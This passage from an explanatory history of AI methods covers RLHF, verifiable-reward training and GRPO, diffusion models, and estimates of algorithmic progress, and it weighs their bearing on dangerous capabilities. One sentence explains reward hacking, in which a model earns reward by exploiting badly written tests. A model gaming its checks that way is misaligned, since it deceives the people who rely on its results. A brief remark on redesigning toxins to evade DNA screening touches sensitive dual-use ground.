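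People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it was no more knowledgeable. Its scores on several standard language tests fell, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining into the last stage of training. On tasks where answers should have used only information in the prompt, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it followed harmful instructions, and when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

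### Why the pretrained model had to come first

Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on language years before InstructGPT, especially in machine translation, where the reward was usually the BLEU score. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) used it to set a record for Chinese-to-English translation in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, but found it hard to keep training stable. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that one popular method did not maximise the expected reward. Their results also suggested that reinforcement learning improved translations only where the pretrained model was already close to producing the correct one.

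Learning to answer from random attempts is difficult because there are so many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that writes ten tokens at random has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular answer. If every attempt receives zero reward, there is nothing to reinforce. A pretrained model that finds the answer 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and training can then make that success more common.

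*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) defends using reinforcement learning for translation but agrees that it would fail without pretraining. In one test on a new kind of text, reinforcement learning raised a pretrained translator's BLEU score from 19.7 to 22.3, while ordinary training on human translations of that text raised it to 28.3. Reinforcement learning was therefore most useful where developers could judge an answer but had no good answers to copy.

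Choshen and colleagues were right that the starting model mattered, but good starting models later became much easier to obtain. Someone who read their paper in 2019 as a forecast that reinforcement learning would contribute little to language models would have been wrong within a few years. To avoid that mistake, the reader would have needed to predict progress in pretraining, which mostly came from other people.

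### Rewards that a computer can check

People don't need to judge a model's answers to mathematics problems when the correct answers are already known. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), Zelikman and colleagues gave a model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, had it attempt many problems, and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then repeated the process. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from training a model 30 times larger in the ordinary way.

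STaR is close to Williams's rule with no baseline and a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, since only correct answers change the model. It also needed a good starting model, and GPT-2 was not good enough even for arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem, because a model can guess the right answer after poor reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

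Software engineers check code with unit tests, which automatically run it and compare its output with the expected result. In 2022 Le and colleagues at Salesforce built CodeRL, a system that used the test results as rewards for a language model. A program that would not compile received a larger penalty than one that ran but gave the wrong output.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm it used to train o1, its model that reasons at length before answering. Four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published its own method. In the contributor notes to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with the idea for the algorithm and with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. They credit Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the final result could produce long chains of reasoning.

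The first version, R1-Zero, learned without any human-written examples of reasoning. A program checked its answers by matching them to known solutions or running code, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, about the same as an early version of o1. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised this to 86.7 percent. The pretrained model could already solve about one problem in six, so training had many correct answers to reinforce from the start.

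*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying it did not use a learned reward model here because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. A program that checks the final answer is harder to fool, though a model can still exploit a badly written test.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the four stages DeepSeek used to fix this in R1. DeepSeek first trained the pretrained model on a small set of readable examples, then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, including one for consistent language. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 examples, which combined the best of the model's own answers with other material. A final round of reinforcement learning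 added a learned reward model for helpfulness and safety, so even a model known for its verifiable rewards was still trained partly with RLHF.

Other groups were very close behind or slightly ahead. The Allen Institute for AI had named and published a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in November 2024, and Moonshot described a similar reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, within days of R1. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, others would probably have released an open equivalent within months.

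### GRPO's group comparison

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The company had introduced it in February 2024 for mathematical reasoning. PPO's critic can be as large as the language model itself, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO removes the critic. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

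Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.38. Other results give different advantages:

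| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves some of the time, and have to find harder ones as it improves.

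GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far a batch can move the model, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The standard formula, which *SVoT* (2026) uses to train a model in spatial reasoning, also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then discouraged only a tenth as strongly as it would be in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *OR Else* (2026) credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying and correcting a bias towards longer answers. Some of the growth in reasoning length during training may therefore come from the formula rather than from better reasoning.

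### Training agents

Developers can use the same formula to train agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, by comparing whole attempts at a task instead of single answers. *DeepDiver* (2025) applies GRPO to searching the open web. In *SmartSnap* (2025), an agent makes several complete attempts at the same instruction, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek also trained V4's specialist models with GRPO.

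Long tasks bring back the problem Williams described in 1992, because an agent may take hundreds of actions and receive one reward at the end. Each attempt is also slow and expensive, and someone has to build the environment and write a reliable check for every kind of task. Since the algorithm is the same for every task, anyone trying to predict dangerous capabilities would probably learn more from which tasks a developer chooses than from whether it uses PPO or GRPO.

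## Diffusion models: statistical physics and density estimation

The language models in the previous sections write an answer from beginning to end, usually one token at a time. Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture or video in many small steps. Diffusion models grew out of attempts to estimate probabilities, and much of their mathematics came from physics.

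### Avoiding an impossible sum

Density estimation means learning from examples how probable each possible outcome is. A network can easily give every image a positive rating that is higher for more realistic images. But turning these ratings into probabilities requires dividing each one by the sum of the ratings for all possible images, called the normalization constant. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so no computer can add up all their ratings. Language models avoid this problem by predicting one token at a time, which only requires a sum over the vocabulary at each step.

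Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, wanted a model that could fit complicated data but whose probabilities a computer could still calculate. They borrowed from the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. Their method repeatedly adds a little noise to the data until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo the steps one at a time. If the steps are small and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), each reverse step is also Gaussian, so the network only has to estimate its mean and variance.

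They tested this on a spiral of points, handwritten digits, small photographs, and binary strings with a 1 at every fifth position. For the strings, the noise flipped digits at random, and the trained network turned random strings into strings with perfectly spaced 1s. The source subfield of diffusion models is density estimation and their ancestor is statistical physics, though one could fairly give physics the credit, as with the transistor.

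Another line of research avoided computing the normalization constant. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen introduced score matching, which fits a model through its score, the slope of the logarithm of the probability. The score shows how to change each pixel to make an image more probable. If an image's rating is φ and the total is Z, its probability is φ/Z, and log(φ/Z) = log φ − log Z. Since Z is the same for every image, it has no effect on the slope. Hyvärinen's method took too much computation for large networks, but in 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that a network could learn the score of noisy data by learning to remove the noise.

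Song and Ermon used scores to generate images in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019). They started from Langevin dynamics, a physics procedure from 1908. The program begins with random pixels, moves them a short way in the direction of the score, adds a little noise and repeats. On its own this works badly, because random pixels are far from any real image and the network has had no training data there. It can also fail to reproduce proportions, even with exact scores, as it did in a toy problem where one cluster held 80 percent of the probability and another held 20 percent. Song and Ermon fixed both problems by training one network on many levels of noise. To generate an image, the program starts with the scores for the highest level and gradually moves to lower ones.

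### Adding noise and learning to remove it

When Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) wrote *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, they knew of no earlier diffusion model that had generated high-quality images. Theirs adds noise in 1,000 steps. With pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, step t turns each value xₜ₋₁ into

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and βₜ rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.8 before a step with βₜ = 0.02, and ε = 0.5. The new value is 0.990 × 0.8 + 0.141 × 0.5 = 0.86. Shrinking the old value slightly keeps the overall spread from growing. After the last step, only about 0.6 percent of the original value is left.

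Training doesn't have to go through the steps one by one, because many small Gaussian steps add up to one large one. After 315 steps, for example, the original value has shrunk to 0.6 of its size and the accumulated noise has a multiplier of 0.8. If the random number for the whole jump is −1.5, a pixel that started at 0.8 is now at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −0.72. Training repeats four operations:

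1. Pick a training image, a step number and a random number for every pixel.
2. Calculate the noisy image in one jump.
3. Give the network the noisy image and the step number, and have it predict the random numbers.
4. Square the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

If the network predicts −1.3 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.04. The network also receives all the other pixels as input, so it can learn that a dark speck in a bright sky is probably noise.

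To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step it removes a small part of the noise that the network predicts, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. At step 315, a prediction of −1.3 would move the pixel from −0.72 to about −0.71 before the program adds fresh noise. Each picture takes 1,000 runs of the network, though later methods need far fewer.

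### Two derivations of one method

Noise prediction also connects diffusion with score matching. At step 315, the noisy versions of a pixel that began at x₀ follow a bell curve with mean 0.6x₀ and variance 0.64. The slope of the logarithm of a bell curve is minus the distance from the mean, divided by the variance. Here the distance is 0.8ε, so the slope is −0.8ε/0.64, or −ε/0.8. Predicting the noise is therefore the same as predicting the score, apart from a known factor. In the example, ε is −1.5, so the slope is about 1.9, which is positive because a higher pixel value would be more probable.

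Ho and colleagues considered this equivalence one of their main contributions. In November 2020, Song, Ermon, Sohl-Dickstein and others described both methods as versions of one continuous process.

The theory of 2015 gives a different weight to the error at each noise level. Ho and colleagues tried leaving the weights out, and compared the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Lower is better. On small photographs, with the variance of each reverse step fixed, they found:

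| What the network predicts | Weights | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the less noisy image | As in the theory | 13.22 |
| Noise | As in the theory | 13.51 |
| Noise | None | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise helped only when combined with dropping the weights, which made training concentrate on heavier noise. Dropping the weights while predicting the mean made training unstable. Song and Ermon's 2019 model had scored 25.32. The best competitor trained without image labels scored 3.26. It was a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

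Ho and colleagues also had a much better network. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had used simple layered networks, whereas the 2020 model combined a design from image processing with attention and encoded the step number the way transformers encode positions. Diffusion models therefore took five years to produce competitive images partly because they needed advances made outside diffusion research. Later developers often used a transformer for the whole denoising network.

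The 2020 model was still mediocre at density estimation. It needed up to 3.75 bits to encode each colour value in a test image, while a transformer that predicted pixels in order needed 2.80. Most of those bits encoded details too fine for people to notice. Anyone who judged diffusion only by density estimation, its original purpose, would have underrated it just as it became useful.

Diffusion models came into wide use in 2022, seven years after the 2015 work, when Stable Diffusion let anyone generate pictures on a home computer. The 2015 work may not have been essential, because Song and Ermon were already generating recognisable images with scores in 2019.

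### Images, video and robot movements

Dieleman (2026) writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that diffusion had taken over image and sound generation by late 2022. An image generator follows a written prompt because the network receives an encoding of the text along with the noisy picture. Developers usually strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. If the predicted noise for a pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance strength of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. For video, the network can remove noise from many frames together, which helps keep a face or a room consistent between frames. Images can also be generated without diffusion. OpenAI described the image generator it added to GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece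 in order, as language models do.

The same formulas work on any list of numbers. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists weather forecasting and the design of proteins and materials among the uses. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) presents them for robots, where the numbers can describe a series of movements. If some human demonstrators steer a robot arm to the left of an obstacle and others steer it to the right, a network trained to predict the average movement would send the arm into the obstacle. A diffusion model can produce either route, depending on the noise it starts from.

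### Text diffusion by late 2026

Text is harder to corrupt gradually, because nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". In 2021 researchers began replacing tokens at random, much as Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had flipped binary digits. The next year others turned the tokens into vectors and added Gaussian noise to them. Dieleman, who worked on two such models at Google DeepMind, recalls that researchers nearly abandoned this second approach after 2023. He suspects that one reason was a 2023 finding that such a model was 64 times less efficient to train than an ordinary language model, but he calls his explanation speculative.

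Google's DiffusionGemma, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced in *DiffusionGemma* in June, uses random replacement. As *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains, the model fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens, revises the whole block in about 12 passes and goes on to the next. An ordinary language model serving one user spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, and it has to fetch them again for each new token. One pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass for a single token. The report compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the ordinary model from which Google made it:

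| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 69.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 69.1 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 303 | 1,479 |

Some of the lost accuracy may come from choosing many tokens at once, since each choice ignores the others made in the same pass. If "San Diego" and "Los Angeles" would both fit, the model can write "San Angeles" and has to fix it in a later pass. The speed advantage also shrinks as a chip handles more requests at once, and at around 32 the ordinary model starts to produce more text in total.

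Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma took less than a tenth of the tokens used to train Gemma 4, so most of DiffusionGemma's knowledge comes from ordinary pretraining. Sigma, the model presented in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026), also started from the parameters of ordinary models. It has up to 8 billion parameters and adds noise to vectors, the approach that had nearly disappeared. It is competitive with token-replacing models on mathematics and programming.

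The strongest commercial text diffusion model is probably Mercury 3, from the American company Inception, whose chief executive, Stefano Ermon, co-wrote the 2019 paper on scores. Inception's October 2026 announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, reports that Mercury 3 outperforms two small, fast models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on a range of tests, at four to eight times their speed. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places it level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's low- and mid-tier models. But one Inception customer found that it completed half of 50 web navigation tasks, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, though 50 tasks on one customer's software is thin evidence.

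No leading language model is known to generate text by diffusion, though a closed model might. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 are autoregressive, and both Dieleman and the DiffusionGemma report describe that design as dominant.

### Credit depends on the capability

Diffusion has so far contributed very little to finding software exploits or automating AI research. Text diffusion could change that, since agents that call a model hundreds of times benefit from speed. Inception had groups of Mercury 3 agents work on improving the model itself, and Hiner reports that they made it 16 percent faster. Someone worried about convincing fake video, however, would rank diffusion among the most important subfields.

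Biological weapons are a more complicated case, because diffusion contributed almost nothing to language models that explain laboratory methods, but many tools for designing proteins depend on it. These tools add noise to the positions of a protein's atoms, or of larger pieces of it, and learn to restore them. RFdiffusion, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington released in 2023, designs proteins this way, including ones that attach to a chosen target. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) uses diffusion to predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, but AlphaFold 2, which made the great advance in predicting protein structure in 2020, did not use it. Diffusion has therefore contributed much more to protein design than to structure prediction.

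Someone could use these tools to redesign a toxin so that it still works but no longer resembles the sequences that DNA suppliers screen for, but they would still need the laboratory skill to make the protein and check that it works. The same tools help with defence. In 2025 Baker's group reported that proteins designed with RFdiffusion had protected mice from snake venom toxins.

Probably no one could have predicted from the 2015 experiments on handwritten digits and photographs of bark that diffusion would take over image generation. By 2022 it had done so, and quickly enough that researchers could reasonably have expected it to take over language as well, but four years later it has not.

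## Experiments that measure which changes mattered

Between 2012 and 2026, developers changed most parts of their language models and also used far more compute each year. To find out which changes mattered, researchers convert each improvement into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

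If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. Successive gains multiply, so researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the gains. Suppose one change gives a gain of 10 and another a gain of 100, for a total of 1,000. The smaller change gets a third of the credit, because log 10 is a third of log 1,000.

### A trend fitted to published models

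Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. (This is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, not the Ho of the 2020 diffusion paper.) They started from the Chinchilla formula, which relates loss to parameters and training tokens, and assumed that better algorithms made each parameter and token worth more by a constant factor every year. They fitted this model to losses on two standard collections of text and found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

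Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms. They were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no comparison in their data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold, and because their method could not separate better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the amount of text a model needs. They estimated that the transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

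Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected to the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. A laboratory can decide how much data to use after seeing how well its algorithms work. If laboratories with better algorithms use more data, the fitted formula attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less data because their algorithms need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

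Whitfill suspected the estimate was too high. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so as a first pass the true yearly rate might be nine times lower. Because the rate compounds, the total would then fall from 22,000 to about 3. Later experiments found that replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a larger gain than that, so selection bias probably can't explain the whole factor of nine, but Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating.

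### Swapping the parts of a transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by training models themselves. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer built from current components, replaced those components with older ones one at a time, and tuned the learning rate after each change. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A revised version of the paper from late 2026 replaces the main figures in the first version, from November 2025.

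| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each attention step | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Rotary encoding marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. SwiGLU and GELU are alternative designs for the network that processes each token between attention steps.

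Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older choice of activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains measured separately for each change predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but trend lines fitted to models of several sizes gave only 1.33. Individual training runs gave 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work best together. If so, an old component might do more harm in a modern model than it did in an older one, and an ablation can exaggerate how much its modern replacement matters.

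At this small scale, all the tested changes, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. Estimates from other papers give further factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenization. Multiplying all of these gives about 76, and 22,000 is 290 times as large.

These results bear on whether withholding papers can slow dangerous progress. RMSNorm and SwiGLU are both on Barnett's list of techniques behind Llama, but by these measurements, a developer who had neither could have made up the difference by using less than a third more compute.

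### LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation for the shortfall when they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes on the same kind of web text. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, and fitted power laws to the rest. The remaining loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern transformers. The retro transformer's exponent was −0.089, so changes made since 2017 had little effect on the exponent.

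The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its slope is steeper. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. The gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one, and it would be about 77 at compute levels typical of 2017. Droppo and Elibol found a similar difference in speech recognition in 2021. Hestness and colleagues had earlier found that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper, but they were comparing recurrent networks with each other.

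Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of typical compute for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues divided the gain as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer trained with Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

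Most of the 2.6 comes from a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, which is taken from other papers. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers suggest that the rest might come from better data, better tokenization and many small innovations, or from an error in their slopes.

The extrapolation spans a factor of about 65,000 in compute, from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used by their largest transformer, at 40 tokens per parameter, to the 2023 figure. To test how much an error in the slopes would matter, they made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe together still accounted for most of it in every case.

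Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the models in these experiments processed only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers probably gain more from longer passages. The evidence that the transformer mattered much more than later refinements is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular total. If the 72 percent is roughly right, machine translation contributed far more to pretraining efficiency than its three entries on Barnett's list of 36 would suggest.

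### How a better method can look worse in a small test

Suppose two methods have the same floor, and the loss above it depends on compute C as follows:

old method: 2 × (C/10¹⁶)^−0.08

new method: 2 × (C/10¹⁶)^−0.10

The gain is the old model's compute divided by the new model's when their losses are equal. To match a new model trained with compute C, an old model needs compute of 10¹⁶ × (C/10¹⁶)^1.25, so the gain is (C/10¹⁶)^0.25.

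| Compute for the new model (FLOP) | Old method's loss with the same compute | New method's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2.89 | 3.17 | 0.32 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.38 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.96 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.46 | 0.32 | 100 |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10¹⁴ FLOP would find that it needed three times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the two methods would look equally efficient. But at the scale of a large commercial model, the new method is a hundred times as efficient as the old one.

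Testing at several sizes helps, because researchers can see the new method's steeper slope before the lines cross. But a small error in the slope becomes a large error when extended over many orders of magnitude, as in the forecast of 485 to 35,860. A method's advantage can also shrink with scale. In a review of the evidence published by Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

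The Chinchilla recipe was hard to spot early. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its gain over Kaplan's recipe by assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct and calculating how much compute Kaplan's allocation wastes. The gain is a factor of 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹, 7 at 10²³ and 18 at 10²⁴. In 2018 the better recipe would have helped very little, and a small test could not have shown how valuable it would become. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the large training runs needed to expose Kaplan's mistake were expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the recipe was worth 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress for large models.

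The transformer was easier to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues' lines for LSTMs and transformers, extended backwards, meet somewhere near 10¹³ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute Vaswani and colleagues used in 2017. The transformer was already far ahead at the scale where translation researchers worked, and it spread quickly. Those researchers could see that it was better, but they lacked the measurements to predict that its lead over LSTMs would keep growing.

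This affects how much secrecy can delay progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to find as compute grows, because even a poor version will clearly beat a well-tuned older method. Someone who built a clumsy transformer for the first time in 2026 would still notice that it was much better than an LSTM. So keeping such a method secret delays others less if everyone's compute keeps increasing. Limiting compute would reduce the gains from known methods and might also prevent the discovery of new ones.

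*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show how training compute can limit the benefit of better algorithms. In the model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further changes nothing until T grows. Real algorithmic improvements probably depend less on scale than this.

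Scale dependence also makes a rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary transformers, which they assume are always half as efficient. A steady yearly rate can therefore come from a single old invention and growing compute budgets.

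### Data or algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure the benefit of better data. Loss is also a poor measure for comparing datasets, because a model trained on encyclopedia articles has an advantage when the test text comes from an encyclopedia.

In September 2026, two researchers compared the benefits of data and model improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public dataset. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, then tested them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. The oldest combination was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The newest was the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute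 for AI, with UltraFineWeb, a dataset whose makers trained a classifier to pick text that improves a model's performance.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved compute efficiency by 12.0 times and the newer recipe by 3.7 times. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44 times, but switching to the newest recipe and dataset together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. The researchers considered the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Even if the effects on scores add up, though, the gains in compute efficiency need not multiply.

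The choice of tests also affected the results. The Pile, a large dataset that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText, but might have beaten it on programming tests. The NeoX recipe also scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it reached a lower loss on one held-out collection of text.

The three main totals are so different partly because they answer different questions:

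| | Trend in published models | LSTM and transformer runs | Recipes crossed with datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Language models of 2014 | An LSTM | GPT-2's recipe and data |
| End of the period | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Performance measure | Loss on two old text collections | Loss on web text | Scores on ten tests |
| Compute for the headline figure | Not fixed | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolated | 10¹⁹ FLOP, trained |
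| Total gain | 22,000 | 3,360 | About 15 |

GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the September experiment could not measure the transformer's contribution, which makes up most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. The two studies' estimates are much closer for later changes to transformer models. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 1.33 or 2.7 for the four changes they tested together, and the September experiment found 3.7 for a broader set. The results fit a history in which one change of architecture brought a very large gain, and better data then did more than later model changes, at least for small models answering general questions.

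The balance could be different at the frontier. A large model can absorb more poor text than a small one, which has little capacity to waste on it. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering became less useful as compute grew, and that it was best not to filter at all with enough compute. The benefit of mixture-of-experts layers may grow instead. Two other papers that Forethought cites put their gain at 7 with 10²² FLOP and 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2 at every scale. Nobody has published an experiment at frontier scale that varies both the data and the model.

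If better data accounted for most of the progress after 2018, the people who refined the transformer deserve less of the credit for that period, and researchers in speech recognition, web search and multilingual text processing deserve more, because developers adapted their methods for cleaning text. Most of these researchers were trying to improve a search engine or a speech recogniser and had little reason to see their work as a step towards dangerous capabilities.

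### Two attempts at a full account

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates improvements to the learning algorithm from longer inputs, hardware-specific optimizations, better data, and changes that bring new behaviour. Its author guesses that the learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correction to its scaling recipe. On this view, most of the rapid progress that people attribute to new algorithms comes from the other categories.

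The essay checks its account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model project. Nanochat matched GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while OpenAI had spent about $43,000 seven years earlier. The essay divides this 600-fold difference into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for data. The author chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show that the account is possible but don't test it. The data estimate is at least close to that of the September experiment, which also started from a version of GPT-2's dataset.

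In the review for Epoch AI, Ho found estimates of efficiency gains in pretraining that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance of it being between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubted that changes in architecture could explain such a large gain. Ho thought better data and scale dependence were both important, but wasn't sure that even the two together could explain it.

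Companies pay a lot for training data, which is one reason to credit data for capability gains. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Distillation from a stronger model can also bring very large measured gains. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train BERT.

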